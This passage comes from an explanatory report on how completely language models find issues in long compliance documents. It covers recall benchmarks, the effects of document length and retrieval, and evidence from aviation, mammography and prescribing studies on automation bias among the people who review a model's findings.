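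The gap is smaller than in the clinical notes, probably because of how the benchmark was scored. A model got credit only if it quoted at least one sentence from the altered passage, so most of the planted flaws left something to quote, like the breach clause with no time limit. A model that correctly reported that a whole clause was missing, but quoted nothing, would have received no credit. The benchmark therefore doesn't measure how often models notice missing clauses.

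In an easier task, the models were given the original contract alongside the altered one and asked whether there was a discrepancy. On one collection, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered yes for 92% to 96% of the contracts with missing content. But its accuracy was only 48% to 50%, which implies that it also answered yes for about 95% of the intact contracts. Its high recall is therefore not evidence that it detected the missing content.

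### When the document mentions the missing term elsewhere

The recital in the data-processing agreement has a close parallel in the clinical notes, which often state a fact twice, once in the patient's history and again in the doctor's reasoning. Fox and colleagues sometimes removed the main statement and left the other in place. Discrimination for the best of the eight judges depended on how much survived:

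| What remained of the fact | Discrimination |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.69 |
| A fragment | 0.61 |
| A second full statement | 0.53 |

With a second statement in the note, the judge was close to guessing, and a reasoning budget did not help.

A careful reader can still find the fact in such a note, so it is fair to ask whether the note is deficient. Fox and colleagues reply that the surviving statement was under a different heading in 55 of 61 cases, so a doctor who looked where the fact belonged would not see it. The note is therefore harder to use, but it still contains the information.

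If a contract states a 48-hour deadline for reporting breaches only in a recital, the supplier may have no duty to meet it, although anyone who searches the agreement for "48 hours" will find the words. A model asked whether the agreement mentions the deadline can correctly answer yes. To find the gap, the reviewer has to ask whether a clause obliges the supplier to report within 48 hours, and the model has to take into account that a recital usually doesn't create an obligation.

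## How does the length of a document affect what is found?

Showing that an agreement sets no deadline is a fairly small task when there are only 40 passages to rule out. A technical file may have a thousand passages, and models generally miss a larger share of the relevant ones as the text gets longer.

A longer document can cause a model to miss more issues, for several reasons. The relevant passages are harder to pick out from similar text. For example, a 200-page technical file may give fifty accuracy figures, of which only two conflict. The evidence for one issue can also be far apart, with one figure on page 31 and the other on page 142. A longer document usually has more issues, so the model has more to report in one answer. The model may also never receive part of the document, because the full text exceeds an input limit or a search failed to select that part. Few tests separate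 these effects, so it is hard to say how much recall a company would gain by fixing any one of them.

Researchers measure length in tokens. In Kensho's figures for the FIND documents, 35,000 tokens fill about 60 pages. At that rate the 200-page file has about 120,000 tokens, and a million tokens would be about 1,700 pages.

### Finding one fact in a long text

In 2023, researchers found that models used information in the middle of a long input less well than information near the start or end. This effect became known as "lost in the middle". Developers also adopted a simple test called "needle in a haystack", in which a model must answer a question using one sentence hidden in a long text. Models soon scored almost perfectly on it, and many people assumed that the models could handle long inputs.

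In *Context Rot*, Hong, Troynikov and Huber argued that the test was too easy because the question and the hidden sentence usually share words. They tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. For each question they wrote eight hidden sentences, some much closer to it in meaning than others, and added more and more irrelevant text around them. In short inputs, the better models found even the loosely related sentences. As the inputs grew, performance fell, and fell faster for the loosely related sentences. The question and the hidden sentence stayed the same, so the extra text must have caused the decline.

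They also added distractors, sentences that almost answer the question. For a question about the best writing advice from a college classmate, one distractor gave advice from a college professor. A single distractor lowered performance, four lowered it further, and the harm grew with input length. The Claude models tended to reply that they could find no answer, while the GPT models more often gave a confident wrong one.

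Contracts contain many distractors, such as the audit deadline in the data-processing agreement, which a model could mistake for the breach deadline. Chroma, which published *Context Rot*, develops software for retrieving short passages, so it has an interest in showing that long inputs are unreliable. But it released its code, and tests by groups without that interest also suggest that long inputs are unreliable.

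Some models now find facts in the middle of a document as reliably as elsewhere. Hong and colleagues tried the hidden sentence in 11 positions and saw no notable difference in performance. In *Not All Needles Are Found* (Ebrahimzadeh and Salili, 2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-v3.2 gave near-perfect answers wherever the facts were hidden. But Claude 4.5 Haiku's accuracy on questions that required some inference dropped to nearly 50% when the facts were in the middle.

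### What newer models have improved

Developers now use harder tests. In one of OpenAI's, a long conversation contains eight near-identical requests, and the model has to pick out a particular one, such as the third. The website CodingFleet collected scores on this and two simpler tests for models from earlier in 2026:

| Test, at about a million tokens | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3 Deep Think |
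|---|---|---|---|
| Find one hidden fact | 96% | 89% | 99% |
| Find eight hidden facts | 74% | 56% | 89% |
| Pick out one of eight similar requests | 74% | 32% | 26% |

Gemini 3 Deep Think was the best of the three at finding one fact but the worst at telling similar requests apart, so a buyer could have inferred almost nothing about the third row from the first.

Scores on the hardest of these tests have since risen sharply. GPT-6 Astra, the version before GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100% on inputs of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3% on inputs of up to a million, according to the software developer Simon Willison. This is good news for compliance review because contracts and policies are repetitive in much the same way as the test inputs. But each test question specifies which request to find and has one right answer, while a reviewer who asks for every issue in a file doesn't tell the model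 which issues to look for or how many there are.

GraphWalks comes closer to that task, because the right answer is a complete set. The model reads a long list of links between coded points and has to search outward from one point. Agentpedia, drawing on Anthropic's own report about its models, reports that Claude Mythos 5 had an F1 score of 91.1 at 256,000 tokens and 79.4 at a million. The older Claude Opus 4.8 scored 85.9 and 68.1. On an easier version, which asks only for a point's immediate parents, Mythos 5 scored 97.5 at a million tokens.

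Newer models are better, but their accuracy on multi-step searches still falls between 256,000 and a million tokens. Some of that loss may come from the task rather than the length, because a longer input in GraphWalks also means a larger network to search, as Hong and colleagues note. A 200-page file is shorter than any of these inputs, so the newest models probably lose little accuracy to length alone when the prompt specifies exactly what to look for.

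### Finding everything

*OOLONG* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) tested models on questions that depend on most or all of a text. The researchers filled the input with short items, such as text messages, and asked how many were spam or whether one category became more common after a certain date. They had removed items that two weaker models both got wrong, so each remaining item was easy by itself. At 128,000 tokens, enough for about 2,000 text messages, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all scored below 50%.

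The scoring makes this look somewhat worse than it is. For a numerical answer, the score is 0.75 raised to the power of the error, so a count that is off by one gets 0.75. A model that counted 410 spam messages when there were 400 would get only 0.06, although its mistake was small. But many questions had no numerical answer, and the models also did badly on a second set of questions about real transcripts of *Dungeons & Dragons* games, which fans had annotated by hand.

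Bertsch and colleagues ran versions of the task without the labelling step and concluded that the difficulty lay in picking out the relevant items and combining them, rather than in labelling them. A high reasoning setting helped the small model GPT-5 nano on short inputs but made little difference beyond 64,000 tokens. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the strongest model on shorter inputs but scored below random guessing at 256,000 tokens, largely because its answers ran past the maximum length.

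These models are from 2025, and current ones would surely score higher. But finding one item is still different from accounting for all of them, and this matters in compliance review because some requirements involve a count. If a technical file is supposed to contain a signed report for each of 60 tests, the reviewer has to find all 58 reports that are present before concluding that two are missing.

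The most direct evidence from real policies comes from the police department's library in *Policy Central*. One of its two systems takes a section of one document and uses Claude Haiku to pick out provisions of another document that might be related to it. Claude Sonnet then checks each candidate. When Haiku chose from a list of 16 provisions that included the right one, the system identified 23 of the 26 known conflicts. When the list held every provision in the document, 614 on average, the system identified only 16 of the 26, the result mentioned earlier.

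Both tests used the same conflicts and the same models. Part of the fall from 23 to 16 came from an earlier step, in which Haiku condensed the documents into provisions and lost about 5% of all the related pairs. The larger loss came in choosing from the longer list. The sample is small, but a drop of this size is hard to dismiss.

### When the evidence lies far apart

Contradictions get harder to find as a document grows, because doubling its length roughly quadruples the number of pairs of paragraphs that could conflict. A model has to detect that two distant passages concern the same thing, even though it does not compare every pair.

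Ebrahimzadeh and Salili tried to measure the effect of scattering facts. They inserted invented facts about fictional characters into Balzac's novels, so that a model could not know the answers from its training, and asked 30 questions about each text. With the facts in a single paragraph and the input as long as each model allowed, the share of stated facts recovered was:

| Model | Input length (tokens) | Ordinary prompt | Prompt that forbids guessing |
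|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1,000,000 | 99% | 97% |
| GPT-5 mini | 272,000 | 89% | 72% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 175,000 | 68% | 67% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 128,000 | 99% | 97% |

Ebrahimzadeh and Salili then spread ten facts through the text in nine patterns. Gemini and DeepSeek did well with every pattern. GPT-5 mini recovered all ten facts when most of them were near the two ends and none when they were clustered in the middle. They treat this as a weakness with dispersed evidence, but the facts it missed were closer together than the ones it found, so difficulty with the middle of the text is a better explanation.

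Claude 4.5 Haiku's results give more support to the idea that distance matters. It got at most 20% of the inference questions right when the facts were split between the beginning and the end, compared with 48% when they were in the same paragraph. However, each pattern was tested with a single quiz per prompt. The paper reports a p-value of about 0.00001 for the difference between GPT-5 mini's scores of ten out of ten and none out of ten. That calculation treats the ten answers in a quiz as independent, but they all came from the same text, and whatever made the model miss one fact probably made it miss the others.

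The last column of the table shows the more practical result. A company that worries about invented findings may tell a model to report only what it can support. That instruction lowered the score by one or two points for three of the four models. For GPT-5 mini, it lowered the score by 17 points at full length, compared with an average of 6 across all lengths, because the model more often replied that it did not know when the fact was in the document. A prompt tested only on short contracts could therefore cause many more missed findings on long ones.

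### When there is more to report

*ExtractBench* (Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues, 2026) tested whether systems return complete records from 370 business documents totalling 4,869 pages. Each system received a document and a list of fields to fill in, such as the name, quantity and value of every holding in a fund. The systems only had to copy out what the document contained, without judging whether anything broke a rule, so the test shows how length affects completeness when no such judgement is needed.

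| System | Up to 10 pages | 11 to 50 pages | Over 50 pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, single request | 88.2 / 87.7 | 75.1 / 69.3 | 83.7 / 26.5 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano, single request | 77.4 / 78.2 | 80.3 / 75.5 | 71.2 / 33.7 |
| GPT-5.5 as an agent | 96.0 / 95.5 | 93.6 / 90.2 | 94.0 / 78.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 as an agent | 90.2 / 90.2 | 79.8 / 78.9 | 89.4 / 87.5 |
| LlamaExtract Agentic Plus | 96.6 / 96.5 | 94.0 / 92.8 | 94.3 / 94.5 |

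The first number in each cell is precision and the second is recall, both in per cent. In short documents the two are nearly equal. In documents of more than 50 pages, about 84% of the values Gemini 3.5 Flash returned were correct, but it returned only about a quarter of what it should have. Under the scoring rules, only missing or extra records can make precision and recall differ, so a gap this large means that the model left out whole records.

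A person who checked Gemini's output against the document would find about five in six values correct and might well trust the list. This is an extreme case of the compliance officer's problem from the technical file, because precision stayed high while recall fell sharply.

Results were worst on very long tables. On tables of more than a thousand rows, every model that answered in a single request had an F1 below 10%, while Claude Opus 4.8 run as an agent reached 87.8%. An agent can write a short program to go through the rows, so it does not have to read and retype them all in one pass. Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues attribute the losses to systems stopping early because they have no strategy for working through a long document in parts. Their company sells LlamaExtract, which ranked first, so outside tests would be a better guide to its lead. The contrast between precision and recall is more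 trustworthy because it appears in competing systems of several kinds.

Most compliance reviews need a much shorter answer than a thousand-row table. A list of 20 findings takes perhaps two or three pages. In FIND, Lovering and colleagues allowed up to 20,000 tokens of output, and no model consistently used the full allowance, so they concluded that output limits did not explain the lower recall on long documents. The length of the answer is more likely to matter when an itemised review needs hundreds of verdicts, or when an agent working through a folder has to report on every former employee's account. For an ordinary list of findings, a model's tendency to stop early is probably a bigger problem than any hard limit.

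### Recall by length in financial documents

Of the tests that report results by length, FIND and FinED-Bench are the closest to real reviews. Each document in FIND has one planted inconsistency regardless of its length, so its results reflect dilution and distance more than the number of issues to report.

| Documents | Average length (tokens) | Average position of the evidence | Found by GPT-5.5 |
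|---|---|---|---|
| Labour statistics reports | 10,000 | 28% of the way through | 92% |
| Credit analyses of new bonds | 12,000 | 37% | 83% |
| Quarterly company filings | 63,000 | 37% | 84% |
| Non-fiction books | 109,000 | 22% | 63% |
| Municipal bond disclosures | 123,000 | 24% | 60% |

Recall is highest on the shortest documents and lowest on the longest, but length does not fully explain the difference. The quarterly filings are about five times as long as the credit analyses, yet GPT-5.5 did equally well on both. The labour reports are also simpler, with only a few tables and straightforward analysis.

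Lovering and colleagues used a regression to separate length from the source of the document and the type of inconsistency. For the two best models in their original test, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each additional 10,000 tokens was associated with a 2.6-point drop in recall. That amounts to a drop of about 23 points between a 10,000-token document and a 100,000-token one. They describe this as a correlation and do not claim that length caused the drop. Longer documents of the same type may also be more complicated, for instance because the company that filed them has more subsidiaries.

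The effect of length appears to be getting smaller. GPT-5's detection rate was 44 percentage points higher in the labour reports than in the bond disclosures, and GPT-5.5's was 32 points higher. Part of that narrowing was unavoidable, because GPT-5's rate in the labour reports was already 87%, which left GPT-5.5 little room to improve there.

Recall on the longest documents would probably have been lower if the experts had planted their errors evenly throughout. In the books and bond disclosures, the evidence lay, on average, less than a quarter of the way through, and Kensho lists finding evidence late in a document among the remaining weaknesses of current models.

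In FinED-Bench, He and colleagues report a steeper decline, with F1 falling from 40% to 17% as documents grew from 2,500 to 50,200 words. The two scores are for different kinds of document. The open model Qwen3-14B scored 40% on tender announcements, and the best score by any model on company bylaws was 17%. The best score was under 10% on bond prospectuses, which are also very long, but 58% on short research reports about shares and 60% on those about industries.

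The types of error also differed between documents. In research reports, He and colleagues focused on wrong dates, units and calculations, and in contracts and legal documents on conflicting clauses, wrong legal references and ambiguous wording. GPT-4o caught wrong units far more often than ambiguous wording, so a legal document would probably have scored lower than a research report of the same length. Regulatory documents were an exception, with a best score of 50%. He and colleagues think this may be because the models had seen similar regulations in training.

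Nine of the 11 models had input limits of 32,768 tokens or fewer, too small for the longest documents. The long-document set was also small, with only 24 documents and 83 errors. The fall from 40% to 17% is therefore weak evidence about the effect of length alone, and even weaker evidence about current models, which can take in a whole prospectus.

Like the early research on single facts, FinED-Bench suggests that errors are hardest to find in the middle of a document. Six of the nine models did worst there. Qwen3-14B, for example, scored 23 on errors near the beginning, 13 in the middle and 21 near the end. Two other models did worst at the beginning, so the pattern was not universal even among older models.

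### Text that never reaches the model

A model can't list an issue on a page it doesn't receive. In their original test, Lovering and colleagues cut inputs at 105,000 tokens to save money, which shortened up to 83 of the 375 documents. This hardly affected their scores because almost none of the planted evidence was in the missing text, but a company can't count on the missing text being free of issues. The same limit would remove roughly the last 25 pages of the 200-page technical file, and if the software gave no warning, every issue on those pages would be silently omitted.

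Models that accept a million tokens have made it less common for a single document to be too long, but collections can still be too large. The police library has 19,737 chunks of up to about 600 tokens each, which could total nearly 12 million tokens. A company with a collection that large usually relies on retrieval.

Most retrieval systems turn each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and return the chunks whose numbers are most similar to the query's. This works well for passages that say the same thing. In *Policy Central*, the search placed one section among the ten nearest neighbours of the other 85% of the time when the two were redundant, but 57% of the time when they conflicted.

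Conflicting rules need not resemble each other. Two rules in the library used similar words to set minimum training times of 20 and 16 hours, and each was the other's nearest neighbour. In another pair, one rule was that narcotics officers never wear uniform off duty, and the other required uniform on extra-duty jobs. Neither appeared among the other's 20 nearest neighbours. A chunk may also contain several unrelated requirements, and its embedding then represents the relevant one poorly.

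A better model cannot make up for this loss, because even a perfect judge would find only 57% of the conflicts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised 73% of the conflicts when it received both sections, so the estimated recall for search and judgement together is 0.571 × 0.731 ≈ 42%. Retrieving more neighbours, re-ranking the results and searching by shared words all failed to raise recall.

Both figures are approximate. The 57% comes from only 14 conflicts, and the true recall is somewhat higher than 42% if conflicts with similar wording are easier both to retrieve and to judge.

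Retrieval is even less reliable when an issue depends on several passages. If a search selects each necessary chunk independently with probability *r*, it selects all *m* of them with probability *r*ᵐ. At *r* = 80%, the chance is 64% for two chunks and 33% for five. The formula is too pessimistic for errors such as a wrong total in a table, because the rows needed to check it are often in the same chunk. It fits a contradiction between distant sections better.

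Rules can be overlooked in the same way as the text under review. In *LLM-Based Detection of Policy-Regulation Conflicts in Philippine Financial Compliance*, Yamzon, Garcia and colleagues compared 323 internal policies with four regulatory manuals of 59,000 to 1.5 million tokens, or very roughly 100 to 2,500 pages. For each policy, software retrieved parts of a manual and a model checked the policy against them for conflicts.

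One study compared ordinary retrieval with RAPTOR, a method that organises a text into a tree of summaries. About 62% of the conflicts reported with ordinary retrieval were real, compared with 63% for RAPTOR, a difference well within chance. RAPTOR also used about 23% fewer prompt tokens. But these figures do not show how many conflicts either method missed. A summary might drop the exception or deadline that a policy breaks, and ordinary retrieval might choose the wrong page of a 2,500-page manual. In either case, the model would miss the conflict because it would compare the policy with rules that the policy satisfies, and correctly report no conflict with them.

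## What do human reviewers do with an incomplete list of findings?

The compliance officer who receives 16 findings on the technical file can check each one. She can also read the file herself to look for issues the model missed. The completeness of the review depends on how many of those she finds. Most of the evidence on how people work with imperfect automated aids comes from cockpits and hospitals, where they have used them for decades.

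### What a person can add

Let *r* be the model's recall and *h* the share of the model's missed findings that the person goes on to find. If the person accepts every real finding on the list, their joint recall is

*r* + (1 − *r*)*h*.

In the technical file, *r* is 70%, so the model missed six of the 20 issues. If *h* is 25%, the officer finds an average of 1.5 of those six, and joint recall is 77.5%. If *h* is 50%, she finds an average of three, and joint recall is 85%. To reach 95%, she would have to find five of the six.

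People also reject some real findings. If the person accepts a share *c* of the real findings on the list, joint recall becomes *rc* + (1 − *r*)*h*. If *c* is 92%, about the rate in a prescribing experiment described below, and *h* is 25%, joint recall is 72%, only two points above the model's recall alone.

The value of *h* is usually lower than the person's ordinary recall. Issues that a model misses are often hard for people too, which would lower *h* even for someone who never saw the list. Seeing the list can also make a person read less carefully.

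### Automation bias in the cockpit

**Automation bias** is the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of checking for oneself. It leads to two kinds of error. In a **commission error**, a person follows a wrong prompt even though other information contradicts it. The officer would make one if she passed on the model's false complaint that the file never describes the user interface. In an **omission error**, a person fails to act because the aid gave no prompt, which can happen when the model silently omits a finding.

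The founding experiments come from aviation. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes a test in which 80 students flew a simple flight simulator. They had to keep a target centred, watch four gauges, and press the right button whenever a gauge went into the red or they passed a marker on a map. Half of them had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers told this group that the gauges and map were always right and that the aid was very reliable but could fail.

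Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Students with the aid missed 41% of the unannounced events, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. The aided students also followed 65% of the wrong instructions, although the gauges in front of them showed that the instructions were wrong.

On average, these students guessed that the aid announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%. They knew it missed some events but still failed to watch for them.

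Professional pilots make such errors too. In a simulated flight described in Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000), nearly all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire warning. Afterwards, the same pilots said in a questionnaire that the warning alone would not justify a shutdown.

Staying vigilant is harder in a cockpit, where events pass in seconds and the pilot has other things to do, than in compliance review, where an officer can spend an afternoon on a file and reread pages. The simulator rates are therefore a poor guide to how many issues the officer would miss, but the same pattern appears in slower work.

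### When software leaves a cancer unmarked

The closest parallel to a list of findings comes from computer-aided mammography, in which software marks suspicious areas on a breast X-ray and a specialist decides whether to call the patient back. A cancer that the software doesn't mark corresponds to a missed finding.

Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography*, gave 20 experienced readers the X-rays of 60 women, half of whom had cancer, with marks from computer-aided detection (CAD) software. The researchers chose many cases in which the software had failed. When the readers did surprisingly badly, the researchers showed the same X-rays without the marks to 19 other readers.

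| What the software did | Cancers | Found by readers with the software | Found by readers without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked the cancer | 10 | 81% | 90% |
| Marked only other places | 11 | 53% | 66% |
| Marked nothing | 9 | 21% | 46% |

Of the 20 cancers that the software missed, readers found about 39% with the software and 57% without it. Even without the software, readers found far fewer of these cancers than of the ones it had marked, so the cancers it missed tended to be hard for people to find too.

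Experienced readers judged that six of the cancers were probably invisible on the X-rays. Even with those six excluded, readers found 33% of the unmarked cancers with the software and 54% without it.

The researchers could not assign readers to the two groups at random, which weakens the comparison. The aided readers also found somewhat fewer of the correctly marked cancers and called back fewer healthy women, so they may have been more reluctant to call anyone back. If that reluctance explains the nine-point gap on marked cancers, subtracting those nine points from the 25-point gap on unmarked cancers leaves about 16. This rough correction suggests that the missing marks did real harm.

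Alberdi and colleagues suggest that readers may have searched an unmarked X-ray less thoroughly, or may have noticed something ambiguous and taken the lack of a mark as a sign that it was harmless. The second explanation matters for compliance review because it means a reviewer can see an issue and still drop it. The officer might notice the technical file's two accuracy figures, assume they come from different tests, and move on because the model did not report a conflict.

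Such reassurance is partly reasonable. Suppose the technical file has 1,000 passages, 20 of which contain one issue each, so a random passage has a 2% chance of containing an issue. If the model flags 14 of these and wrongly flags two others, six issues remain in 984 unflagged passages, a chance of about 0.6%. An officer reading the unflagged passages would then find less than a third as many issues per hour as one reading the file before the model's review. An officer with other files waiting has a reason to stop, although the remaining issues may be serious.

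Readers may also fail to notice when an aid gets worse. In an earlier trial with the same readers, the software missed about 30% of the cancers, and in the new set it missed two-thirds. Of the ten aided readers who answered a questionnaire, four thought it had missed the same proportion as before, and five found its marks more useful. If a company moved its model from short contracts to long technical files and recall fell, its reviewers might not notice either.

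### A missed error beside a false alarm

A model's list of findings typically contains some false alarms and omits some real issues. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) tested that combination in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*. They asked 120 senior medical students to prescribe drugs for nine invented patients. Each patient's list of drugs included one that would be dangerous. For some patients, the students had no software support. For others, the software warned about the dangerous drug. For the rest, it gave no warning about the dangerous drug but raised a false alarm about a safe one.

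| Software support | Dangerous drugs that students failed to catch |
|---|---|
| None | 49.1% |
| Correct warning | 8.3% |
| No warning, and a false alarm about another drug | 77.8% |

The students had a drug reference available, and the researchers had told them to double-check every time because the alerts were occasionally wrong. They caught 51% of the dangerous drugs without software support, but only 22% when the software failed. If a model finds 70% of the issues and a person accepts every real finding, the joint recall formula gives about 85% when *h* is 51% and about 77% when *h* is 22%.

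The experiment cannot separate the effect of the missing warning from that of the false alarm. After dealing with the false alarm, students may have felt that they had already found the problem with the prescription. This hardly weakens the result for compliance review, since the officer's list also has both missing findings and false alarms.

### Physicians and language models

Most experiments with language models test how people respond to wrong advice, so they measure commission errors better than omission errors. The 2025 study by Biro and colleagues of AI-drafted messages to patients, mentioned earlier, is closer to ordinary review. According to PCMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians edited 18 drafts, four of which contained errors. Epocrates reports that 13 to 15 of the physicians did not adequately address the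 errors.

These physicians were checking draft replies, not a list of findings. The study shows that people who check a model's work can miss most of its errors. It does not show how much of this is due to automation bias, because it had no comparison group working without AI drafts, and a busy physician might overlook the same errors in a colleague's draft.

*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes a randomised trial in which physicians using a language model showed significant automation bias when its advice was wrong. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three other randomised trials. In the earliest, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well by itself. In the second, physicians using GPT-4 scored higher on managing patients but took longer. In the third, from 2026, working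 with AI improved physicians' diagnoses, but they were still not clearly better than the AI alone.

If physicians accepted everything the model got right and added a few things of their own, the team would always beat the model alone. It did not reliably do so, which suggests that physicians rejected some good advice, added little, or both. Diagnosis differs from searching a document for every fault, so this is only indirect evidence about *h*.

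People can add much more when they review independently. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) studied reviews of the instruction files that tell AI coding agents how to behave. In 109 of the 139 cases (78%) where people and AI reviewed the same AI-written file, people raised a concern that the AI had missed. Missing content accounted for 24.6% of the human comments and 5.4% of the AI comments. The 78% is not an estimate of *h*, because nobody counted the problems that both had missed, and many of the human concerns were about whether a rule should exist at all. The study does suggest that human review is most valuable for finding missing content, where models are weakest.

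### Lawyers and compliance staff

There are few experiments with lawyers, auditors and compliance staff. The most relevant is *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026), a controlled study of 66 law students. In California, when a person sued over a debt does not respond, the court must check that the case papers meet a set of legal requirements before it can rule for the company that owns the debt. The students checked these papers, which average about 55 pages per case, either alone or with a language-model assistant.

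Students with the assistant were 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9% faster. The gains were largest on requirements that involved a long search through the documents, where students made up to 62% fewer errors.

This is good evidence that a model can help people review legal documents, but the assistant gave a recommendation on each of seven fixed requirements, citing supporting passages, rather than an open-ended list of faults. If it wrongly judged a requirement satisfied, the student still had a verdict and a quotation to check. When a model lists only the faults it notices, the reviewer has no verdict or quotation to check for the faults it misses.

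Worledge and colleagues describe three other experiments on legal work. In one, 59 law students drafted documents with GPT-4. In another, 206 law students received AI summaries or highlighting of legal complaints. In the third, four software lawyers checked dataset licences with a model's help. That experiment found large time savings but did not measure the change in accuracy. None of the three gave reviewers a list of findings with known gaps and counted what else they found. The best figures for *h* in compliance review therefore come from medicine and aviation, and a company that wants its own figure will have to measure it.

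In a survey by Enhesa, a company that tracks regulatory changes for businesses, 40% of compliance teams always or often acted on AI-generated regulatory guidance without expert review (Wright, 2026, *Teams that skip AI output verification accuracy suffer for it*). Teams that skip such checks are nearly three times as likely to report a regulatory fine (Hodge, 2026, *Compliance teams failing to check their own AI outputs, says report*).

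The link with fines is only a correlation. Teams that skip checks may also be understaffed, work under more regulations or have generally weaker controls, and any of these could lead to fines. Enhesa also has a commercial interest in companies paying for expert regulatory information. The 40% figure is more useful because *h* is often zero for those teams.

### Does an aided reviewer still do better than an unaided one?

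An aid can cause automation bias and still be worth having. In Skitka's first experiment, students with the aid responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for those without it. They did worse than the unaided students on events the aid handled badly, but this loss was smaller than their gain on events it handled well. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a study in which AI raised the accuracy of 40 clinicians reading knee scans from 87.2% to 96.4%, even though automation bias caused almost half of the remaining mistakes.

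The results from mammography are less favourable. In the large trial that preceded Alberdi's study, 50 readers did about equally well with and without the software. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists found 42.1% of a set of difficult cancers with software and 32.2% without it. With the software, they also called back more of the women without cancer (23.9% compared with 16.9%), so part of the gain may have come from being more willing to call people back. *Improved Cancer Detection Using Artificial Intelligence* cites a 2015 study of 271 radiologists and more than 300,000 patients that found no benefit from the software of the time.

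Whether the aid helps depends on how good it is and how good the person was to begin with. Let *u* be the person's recall without the aid. The aided reviewer does better when *r* + (1 − *r*)*h* is greater than *u*, or equivalently when

*r* > (*u* − *h*) / (1 − *h*).

If students behaved as they did in the prescribing experiment, including ignoring some correct warnings, they would do as well with the aid as without it if it caught about 41% of the dangerous drugs. Many models have higher recall. The calculation assumes that students would behave the same way whatever the aid's recall, but they would probably rely less on an aid that often failed.

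Relying on an incomplete list can reduce recall more for a skilled and careful reviewer than for a weaker one. The people who reviewed the Chinese national standards found 83% of the errors unaided, and the best model found 52%. If those people had worked from the model's list and found a quarter of the errors it missed, they and the model would together have found 64%. To match their unaided result, they would have had to find about 65% of the errors the model missed.

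Few real reviews get that much care, however. Attorneys at the Los Angeles court in Worledge and colleagues' study spend an average of four minutes on a case, although trained research assistants needed about 14. Of the 188 rulings for the debt owner that the researchers checked, 4% had defects that should have prevented the ruling. A reviewer with a model's help will usually do better than one working that quickly without it.

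Even if a model helps reviewers find more issues on average, it can change which issues they miss. Two unaided reviewers tend to overlook different things, so one may catch next year what the other missed this year. If a company runs the same model on every file and its reviewers mostly check the model's list, they may miss the same kinds of issue each time.

### What helps reviewers find more

The most direct countermeasure is for the person to review the document before seeing the model's list. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which people relied less on wrong advice when they had to decide before seeing it. But physicians in the 2026 trial improved whether they consulted the AI first or used it as a second opinion, so people can sometimes benefit without reading first.

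Telling the officer to look for problems before reading the model's list may not be enough. The readers in Alberdi and colleagues' study were told to examine the X-rays in the normal way before looking at the software's marks, and they still missed most of the cancers the software had not marked. A stricter procedure would require the officer to write down her own findings before opening the model's list. She could still change her mind about a finding, but she would have to do so explicitly.

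Some people change correct judgements after seeing a machine's answer. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, saw an AI's estimate, and could then revise their own. In 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%), wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgement about whether the share was above a threshold. Good advice led them to correct a wrong judgement in only 29. If the officer's original findings were written down, a colleague could at least see what she had dropped.

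Reading first also loses much of the time the model was supposed to save. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on legal AI, agrees with Chen and colleagues that finding an omission means redoing the work. A reviewer can avoid redoing all of it by rereading only the riskiest sections.

Training and warnings have mostly reduced commission errors, in which people follow a wrong instruction, rather than omission errors, in which they miss something the aid failed to report. Omission errors are the greater concern with an incomplete list. In a second experiment, Skitka's group gave all participants an aid that failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. Some participants learned only that they could verify the aid's instructions, others that they must, and a third group also learned about automation bias and its two errors. The lesson about bias cut commission errors from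 3.84 to 2.59 out of six but had no significant effect on omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six across the experiment. Adding the word "Verify" to each of the aid's instructions reduced neither kind of error.

Such reminders fail for omissions because a label reminding the officer to verify a finding can appear only next to a finding, and the list has no finding about the missing monitoring plan.

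Reviewers may check a model's output more if they have seen it fail than if they have only been warned that it can. *Check the box!*, a study of AI in hiring, cites experiments in which people who had encountered a system's errors during training checked its output more afterwards. A company could show its reviewers real files in which the model had missed something serious, or plant errors in their work. Companies would still need to test whether this improves *h* in compliance review, and for how long.

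Explanations can persuade people to accept wrong advice, though *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that they help when checking the advice is much easier than doing the task alone. A citation to the right page therefore helps reviewers spot false alarms but not missed findings.

Making people responsible for the result has had mixed effects. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues held some professional pilots accountable for their performance, and this had no significant effect. Pilots who felt accountable, regardless of whether they were held accountable, made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful to start with. BrainFacts reports that reminding people they were responsible for a hiring decision did not help either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that the size of automation bias varies with accountability, the task and the interface. Having the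 officer sign the review is sensible for other reasons, but it may not make her read more.

A second reviewer does not help much if both people depend on the same aid. In Skitka's second experiment, pairs of students missed as many events the aid did not announce as students working alone did, although the second student also had arithmetic to do. But in mammography, *Improved Cancer Detection Using Artificial Intelligence* reports that having two people read each X-ray raises the share of cancers found by 5 to 15%. The second reader examines the whole X-ray, which suggests that a second compliance reviewer should read the file and not just recheck the list.

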